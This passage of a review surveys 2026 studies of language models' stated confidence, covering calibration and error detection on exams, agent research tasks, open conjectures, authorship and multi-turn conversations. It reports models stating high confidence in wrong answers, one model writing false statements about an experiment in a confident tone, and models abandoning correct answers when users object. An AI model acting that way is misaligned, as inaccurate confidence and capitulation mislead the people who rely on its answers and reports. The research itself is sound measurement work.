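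Such changes don't follow release dates closely. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, calibration error fell by 11 points, but accuracy rose by 13, so the fall isn't evidence of lower reported confidence. An August 2025 version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard already included a model with an accuracy of 20.32% and a calibration error of 34, which puts its mean confidence at 54% or less. Only one entry added since then has a lower error. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for some newer entries, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has an accuracy of 46.12%.

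As with SimpleQA, the choice of questions makes older models look more overconfident, which exaggerates the improvement in newer ones. A question went forward to human review only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 70% confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and gets 300 of them wrong. If the exam keeps only those 300, the model's accuracy on the exam is zero and its calibration error is 70 points, even though it was perfectly calibrated on the full set. GPT-4o was a leading model at the time, so the selection probably inflated its calibration error. Later models played no part in the selection.

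An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answer keys for text-only chemistry and biology questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this, according to the February 2026 version of the exam's Wikipedia article. When a key is wrong, a model that answers correctly with high confidence counts as overconfident. The Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version called HLE-Rolling.

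The leaderboard has no measure of discrimination, so it can't show whether any model's confidence would help to flag its errors.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench in July 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that they wouldn't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each of four types:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom
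- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
- words at a given position in a well-known book
- facts a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time stating a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 meant a random guess. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25.

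Because the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the last column of this table gives the score, *a*(1 − *a*), that each model would have received if it had always stated its overall accuracy *a* as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
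| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The Claude models improved at reporting confidence. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a much better Brier score, so accuracy can't explain the gain. Opus 4.6 was only 1.5 points more accurate than Opus 4.5, and its Brier score fell by 0.046 (lower is better). Both newer models beat the constant forecast by a wider margin than their predecessors did, which requires better discrimination or less calibration error.

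Newer models weren't always better, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, behind both older Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

Within a generation, larger models had better scores than smaller ones. Opus beat Sonnet each time, and GPT-5 at its standard setting (0.117) beat GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133). At low reasoning effort, however, GPT-5 scored 0.141, worse than both smaller models. The OpenAI scores should be read with some caution because ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted refusals as random guesses with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 19% of the questions, and most refusals across the test were over copyright in the book questions.

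The mixture of question types makes errors easier to detect than they would be in ordinary use. A model that got 25% of the unknowable questions and 90% of the others right, and stated those percentages as its confidence, would beat the constant forecast by 0.079, exactly Claude Opus 4.6's margin. It would only need to distinguish unknowable questions from the rest, and its stated confidence would not show which of its other answers were wrong.

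ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that two models did better than a human. This was one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, and who scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5%. The models' lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between their own runs.

### Recognising AI-generated portraits

In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits, a third of them real photographs and the rest AI-generated. Each model saw four labelled examples, then judged one portrait at a time as real or AI and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers tested 14 models in June 2026 and five newly released ones about four weeks later.

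Most of the models tested in June were overconfident. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 28 points for Mistral Medium 3.1. In July, mean confidence was 0.1 points above accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.7 points below it for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

As with Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy explains much of this. Llama 4 Maverick's mean confidence was 87.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's was higher, at about 93%, but it was right far more often. The June group also included three models that weren't overconfident, among them GPT-5.5 (−6.8) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−3.3). So the comparison between the months partly reflects which companies' models were in each group.

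Kim and colleagues gave real and AI portraits equal weight when measuring accuracy, although there were twice as many AI portraits. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait but mistook almost a quarter of the real ones for fakes. It got 92.4% of the 198 portraits right, and its weighted accuracy was 88.6%. Its mean confidence was about 83%, nearly 10 points below the share of portraits it got right. Its Brier score of 0.070 was the best in the study, but if that score counts every portrait equally, Fable 5 would have done just as well by stating 92.4% confidence every time.

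Kim and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by subtracting each model's mean confidence in its wrong answers from its mean confidence in its right ones. In June, most models were within 2 points of zero, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 7.8. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 8.5, Claude Fable 5 reached 9.3 and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna reached 12.4. These larger gaps are better evidence of progress in error detection than the calibration figures, because higher accuracy alone wouldn't produce them.

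It's still hard to say how much better the detection became. A difference in means doesn't determine AUROC. Model B in the ten-answer example had a difference of only 7.6 points but an AUROC of 0.98, because its numbers varied little. The July leaders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made only 18 and 15 mistakes, so a handful of portraits could change the result. Across repeated runs, mostly with different labelled examples, the models' verdicts also changed on about a quarter of the portraits.

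### Models that judge other models' text

Developers often use a language model to grade text, for instance to decide whether a source supports a claim. In September 2026, Hsiao compared older and newer models on 2,700 such decisions, using two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, with guidance on how to use the scale. The new prompt also warned the model that it had been "consistently overconfident" and told it to argue for both verdicts before choosing one.

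These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, using groups of equal size.

| Older → newer model | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.4 | 8.0 → 12.7 | 4.1 → 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 5.9 → 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7 → 13.1 | 13.5 → 11.2 |
| Average of five older → five newer models | 11.3 → 11.0 | 6.7 → 7.9 |

With the standard prompt, the newer models were no better calibrated on average, and the latest GPT and Claude models were worse than their predecessors. The new prompt improved calibration in all ten models, slightly more in the older ones.

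Almost all of the reduction in error came from the warning. Adding the warning alone cut the error by 4.5 points for the older models and 3.6 for the newer ones, while adding the debate alone changed it by 0.2 points at most. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that calling GPT-3.5 "a cautious GPT" hardly changed its numbers, so the effect evidently depends on the wording of such instructions or on the model that receives them.

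The newer models did have one advantage with the full new prompt. Their accuracy, averaged over true and false cases, rose by 0.7 points, while the older models' fell by 1.8. A developer can therefore use the prompt that gives better calibration on a newer model without making its verdicts less accurate.

Hsiao also had models grade summaries and compared the scores with experts' ratings. Scores based on stated confidence agreed better with the experts in each newer GPT generation, while agreement for scores based on token probabilities rose and fell. This comparison measures how well the scores rank summaries by quality, but not whether a judge gives lower confidence to its own mistaken verdicts.

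### AUROC across generations

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of discrimination. In March and April 2026, 33 models answered the same 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and stated a confidence from 0 to 100, without being prompted to reason first.

| Models, older to newer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 → 4.6 → 4.7 | 0.708 → 0.798 → 0.806 → 0.792 |
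| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 → 4.6 | 0.773 → 0.795 → 0.777 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash → 3 Flash | 0.623 → 0.728 → 0.731 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 0.712 → 0.765 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → V3.2 | 0.716 → 0.734 |
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 → 0.771 |

AUROC rose at some point in most of these model lines, but often in one step, with little change afterwards. OpenAI's models were an exception. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.649, well below the 0.793 of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from the year before. Technical problems cut several runs short, including Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which covers only 981 questions.

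A model's AUROC can rise because the model has become better at reporting low confidence in its wrong answers, or because it has stopped making the confident mistakes that used to lower the score. To tell these apart, Cacioli looked at the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence.

Gemma 3 27B had 321 such questions, and Gemma 4 31B answered 83% of them correctly. On the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower, and its confidence in its new mistakes averaged 91%. Most of the large gain in AUROC therefore came from better answers.

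Claude Opus 4.1 had 80 such questions, and Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of them. On the remaining errors, confidence fell from 89% to 81%, which Cacioli counts as a genuine improvement in self-monitoring. However, confidence fell just as much on the questions Opus 4.5 corrected, from 86% to 78%, so Opus 4.5 was still slightly more confident in its wrong answers to these 80 questions than in its right ones. It seems to have become better at recognising hard questions, which helps to flag errors across a whole exam, but no better at telling which of its answers to them were wrong.

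Discrimination also varied by subject. Averaged over all 33 models, AUROC was 0.750 for applied professional subjects such as law and medicine, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. In Del and colleagues' results, however, law was one of the weakest subjects, so a ranking of subjects from one test may not hold in another.

### The newest models and the shortage of errors

As models improve, many tests no longer produce enough mistakes to measure discrimination. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gave five OpenAI models 108 diagnostic choices. AUROC was 0.873 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.644 for GPT-5 nano and 0.919 for GPT-5. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so it has no AUROC. The other figures are fragile because GPT-5 made about six mistakes and GPT-4.1 mini about four. With four mistakes, moving one from the lowest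 confidence to the highest changes AUROC by 0.25.

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, October 2026) had the same problem with GPT-6 Sol, which missed only one of 172 questions from Spanish medical exams. A second test was more informative. It used 52 descriptions of difficult cases, each with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. GPT-6 Sol stated a probability for every option and chose correctly in 40 cases. Its AUROC was 0.872, and all 23 answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90% were correct. With so few answers, the true accuracy at that confidence level could still be as low as 86%.

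The researchers also ran two small models locally, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, which had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.62 on the same cases. These scores are no better than those Xiong and colleagues reported for the leading assistants of 2023, though the questions were different. Newer small models therefore don't necessarily report useful confidence.

Madrid-García and colleagues also included 18 cases in which none of the listed diagnoses was correct. A model that divides its probability among the listed options assigns none to the possibility that all of them are wrong. Even when the researchers added "None of the above" to the list, GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

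*EarthRecord* (2026) gives AUROCs for several models that were current in November. The models worked as agents, using satellite images to answer questions about land change.

| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 71% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 72% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.79 | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 87% | 78% |
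| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 86% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.70 | 59% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 74% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 94% | 90% |

AUROC rose slightly from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol even though the difference between the two means shrank from 13 points to 9, which is another reason for caution with the portrait results. Gemini 3 Flash stated high confidence almost regardless of whether it was right. Google's small models behaved similarly in other tests. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) had small models mark student work. Gemini Lite used only three confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.757 for GPT Nano and 0.857 for Claude Haiku.

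The companies' models also use the scale so differently that a threshold chosen for one can be useless for another. In the satellite test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported 90% confidence or more in only 1.9% of its runs, and all of those were right. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1% of its runs, and 84.9% of those were right. A user who accepted only answers at 90% or above would have to check nearly all of Opus 5.5's answers but would accept most of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes.

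## Search, conversation and open mathematics: 2026 tests beyond exam questions

Apart from the satellite-image agents, the models in these tests mostly answered one self-contained question at a time. People also give models longer jobs, such as searching a folder of contracts or attempting a proof, where stated confidence can go wrong in more ways. Errors can enter at many steps. If ten steps must all be right and each is 97% reliable, the result is right only 74% of the time. A model may also have no sign that it missed something. An agent that reads a contract but never opens the later amendment can give a clear, consistent and outdated answer. Much of the error detection in earlier tests also seemed to come from recognising the kinds of question a model often fails, which may not help with a problem that nobody has solved.

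### Research agents and buried evidence

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) audited research agents from six laboratories in September. The test used a folder of invented finance and insurance documents and 41 questions, each designed to need two to five linked look-ups. For example, to say whether a fund may buy more of a security, an agent must find the rules in force on the meeting date, the limit they set and the fund's current value, in documents that don't refer to each other.

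Each model answered every question three times under two conditions. In the clean condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the buried condition, it held the whole collection. With each answer, the model had to give a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used.

Burying the evidence lowered every model's accuracy, from 83–89% to 67–80%. The models still got at least 92% right when a question needed two look-ups, but only 38–71% when it needed five.

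In the buried condition, the models stated a confidence of 80 or above for 72% of their wrong answers and below 50 for only 9%. The published counts show that 97% of the right answers were also at 80 or above, so a confidence below 80 was still a strong warning of error. Someone who checked every answer below 80 would have read 64 of 723 answers and found 47 errors, but missed the other 120.

The 72% also depends on the grading. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". A provisional regrading removed many of the apparent errors, which lowered the share to about 50%.

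The models differed greatly in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROCs in this table are calculated from Sánchez's counts in four confidence bands. They are rough because they treat answers in the same band as ties and rely on the original grading.

| Buried condition | Accuracy | Answers at 90 or above | Accuracy of those | Wrong answers at 80 or above | AUROC from bands |
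|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79% | 118 of 123 | 81% | 24 of 26 | 0.57 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 74% | 101 of 123 | 78% | 25 of 32 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 103 of 114 | 80% | 22 of 31 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78% | 81 of 118 | 89% | 18 of 23 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 85 of 122 | 92% | 16 of 23 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 74% | 76 of 123 | 93% | 15 of 32 | 0.85 |

GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top band, including all 123 in the clean condition. Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more, and its top band was only about five points overconfident, compared with 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-Max did better than Fable 5 by this measure, although Sánchez presents Fable 5 as the model with the best separation. Checking the 47 Qwen answers below 90 would have found 27 of its 32 errors.

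GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence stayed at about 98% as difficulty increased, while its accuracy fell from 97% on an easy chart-reading quiz to 83% in the clean condition and 79% in the buried condition. Fable 5's average confidence didn't follow its accuracy closely either. Across the same three tests, its confidence was 89%, 92% and 88%, while its accuracy was 97%, 89% and 78%.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, running out of search budget was a better warning of error than the stated confidence. This happened in 25 cases, where the agent had to answer with what it had found. Those cases included 14 of its 26 errors but only 11 of its 97 right answers, an AUROC of about 0.71. A missing confidence number was also a warning, since all 14 replies without a readable one in the buried condition, across the six models, were wrong.

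A single confidence score for a whole answer also can't show which part is wrong. Sánchez reports, for example, that while helping to write the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about the experiment in the same confident tone.

Low confidence doesn't always mean a likely error, though. In *EarthRecord*, the satellite-image test, Claude Opus 5.5 stated confidence below 70% in 37% of its runs, and 79% of those runs were still correct. Anyone checking them all would mostly have confirmed correct answers. In Sánchez's audit, by contrast, about three quarters of the answers with confidence below 80 were wrong. A threshold for checking answers therefore has to come from graded examples of the same model doing the same kind of work.

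As in earlier tests, such examples can correct calibration but not discrimination. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested multiple confidence scores, including the model's own overconfident one. After rescaling, every score had an ECE of 0.020 or less, but the scores still differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

### One hundred open conjectures

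Before starting work, a model can also state how confident it is that it will succeed. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. In August they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, with access to the literature and computing tools.

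The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five with faulty statements. Of the remaining 87, the model solved nine, with proofs checked in Lean. Its mean stated chance of success was 0.617, but its actual success rate was 0.103. If its stated probabilities had been accurate, it would have solved about 54.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and always stating the actual success rate would have scored about 0.093.

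| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

Solved problems tended to have higher forecasts than unsolved ones, with an AUROC of 0.714, but this estimate is very uncertain because only nine problems were solved. Five of the nine came from two groups of closely related problems, so they are not fully independent evidence. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups in an analysis of 92 problems, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906. The forecasts may therefore have ranked the problems very well or no better than chance.

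The design may also have affected the ranking. The model chose the problems itself and kept none that it rated below 50%, so the study doesn't show whether the model could have recognised hopeless ones. Khaitan and colleagues also didn't establish that it put the same effort into every problem. If it put more into those with high forecasts, the extra effort would have helped those forecasts come true.

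High forecasts often went with a real idea for a proof. The model's typical mistake was to treat a reduction as a solution. For example, it gave 90% to one problem about minimal surfaces but only reduced it to inequalities it couldn't prove. The model had not yet reached the difficult step when it made the forecast.

These numbers are not reliable as probabilities, but they might help a mathematician with limited time decide which problems to try first. Four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more were successes (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). Correcting the probabilities would help only a little. Replacing each forecast with the success rate in its band gives a Brier score of 0.083, barely better than the 0.093 from using one constant forecast, even though the correction is fitted to the same results it is scored on. Once a proof exists, there is little reason to rely on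 the model's confidence, because Lean can check the proof.

### Naming the author of a text

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked them to name its author and state their confidence, without web search or a list of candidates. The author could be almost anyone, so low confidence was usually appropriate. The study appeared in November and included some of the newest models.

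| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Wrong at 80% or more, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17% | 27% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23% | 17% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22% | 15% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | 5.1% |

The Claude models tended to understate their chances, while both Gemini 4 models were overconfident and DeepSeek's model was extremely overconfident. The last column partly reflects how often each model states 80% or more, so a model that never did would score a perfect zero regardless of its other results.

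Fable 5.2's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its calibration suggests. It stated 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Its overall accuracy was 27%, so only about 7% of the rest were right. Even this two-way split gives an AUROC of about 0.88. A threshold at 25% would therefore work very well, even though a stated confidence of 25% seems to mean that the answer is probably wrong.

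The models may do well here because recognising an author depends on having seen that author's writing, and they can report familiarity quite accurately. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it reported knowing well, and of less than 2% of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all. An agent has no similar cue when it has missed a document.

### Repetition and contradiction in conversation

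A user can change a model's stated confidence without adding evidence, by asking for more detail, repeating the question or objecting to the answer. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested neutral follow-ups such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Three models each discussed 15 questions over five turns and, for comparison, answered the same questions five times in fresh chats.

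On factual questions, stated confidence didn't change between the first turn and the fifth. On open-ended questions, it fell by 9.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 2.6 for GPT-5.2 and 0.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average covers only five questions, so these results show little more than that the models had no large drift in common.

Harshavardhan also reports that calibration improved when models answered the same question again in fresh chats, with Gemini's ECE falling from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second. But a fresh chat contains no trace of the earlier one, so the order of the attempts can't matter. The drop almost certainly comes from the scoring, which makes the study's other turn-by-turn calibration figures doubtful.

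In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effects of repetition, agreement and contradiction by changing only the user's second message. Most tests used 200 questions for each model and dataset. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, where 59.5% of first answers were right.

| User's second message | Accuracy afterwards | Change in mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 57.0% | −10 points |
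| Agrees and asks again | 56.5% | −10 points |
| Objects and supplies a wrong answer | 44.5% | −17 points |
| Objects and supplies the right answer | 84.5% | −15 points |

Confidence fell even when accuracy rose by 25 points, so a drop in confidence after a user objects is not evidence that the new answer is worse. The pattern didn't hold in other model families. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more confident after all four messages, and two other sizes of Qwen2.5 became slightly more confident when the user agreed.

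When the user insisted on a wrong answer, the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell from 0.497 to 0.375. Tran doesn't count this as an improvement, because mean confidence stayed about 30 points below accuracy. Mean confidence was only 28% on the first turn, although the same model mostly stated 95% or more with Cacioli's prompt. The AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.564 to 0.729, while that of token probability fell from 0.852 to 0.630. P(True), the self-check that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, stayed at about 0.86. So a signal that detects errors well on the first turn may do worse after an objection.

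Asking again did little to find errors. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none of the 81 wrong answers that the model had already repeated once. Explicitly inviting the model to abstain filtered out errors better. Qwen2.5 7B then declined to answer 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice, but also 62% of those it had got right twice. This raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 58% to about 90%, but left only a quarter of the original answers.

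Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, also had a user try to talk the model out of its answer. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ and Natural Questions. The ECE of stated confidence rose in eight of the nine model-dataset combinations, and the average increase across all nine was 10.7 points. The largest rise was for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, from 22.0 to 41.7 points.

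For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, Zhang and colleagues found that ECE rose from 43.6 to 58.2 points, whereas Tran found a fall. The two studies used different prompts and objections. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the same drop in stated confidence could improve calibration in one setting and worsen it in another. A threshold chosen from first replies may not work after an argument, so it is better applied to the confidence stated in the first reply.

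Objections can also make models abandon right answers. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate chat, "You are wrong!" After "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 of its 133 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only six mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned only nine right answers after "Are you sure?" but 93 of 131 after "You are wrong!" Gemini 3 Pro abandoned two of its 169 right answers after the first prompt and 14 after the second.

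Saadat and Nemzer asked for a confidence from 1 to 100 in another chat, so their study doesn't show how an objection changes the number. They added the stated confidence to a model's score when the answer was right and subtracted it when wrong. This is not a proper scoring rule, because a model with a 60% chance of being right gets its highest expected score by stating 100. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest total, 13,795. Saadat and Nemzer take this as a sign that it was more confident in its right answers, but it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 after every answer.
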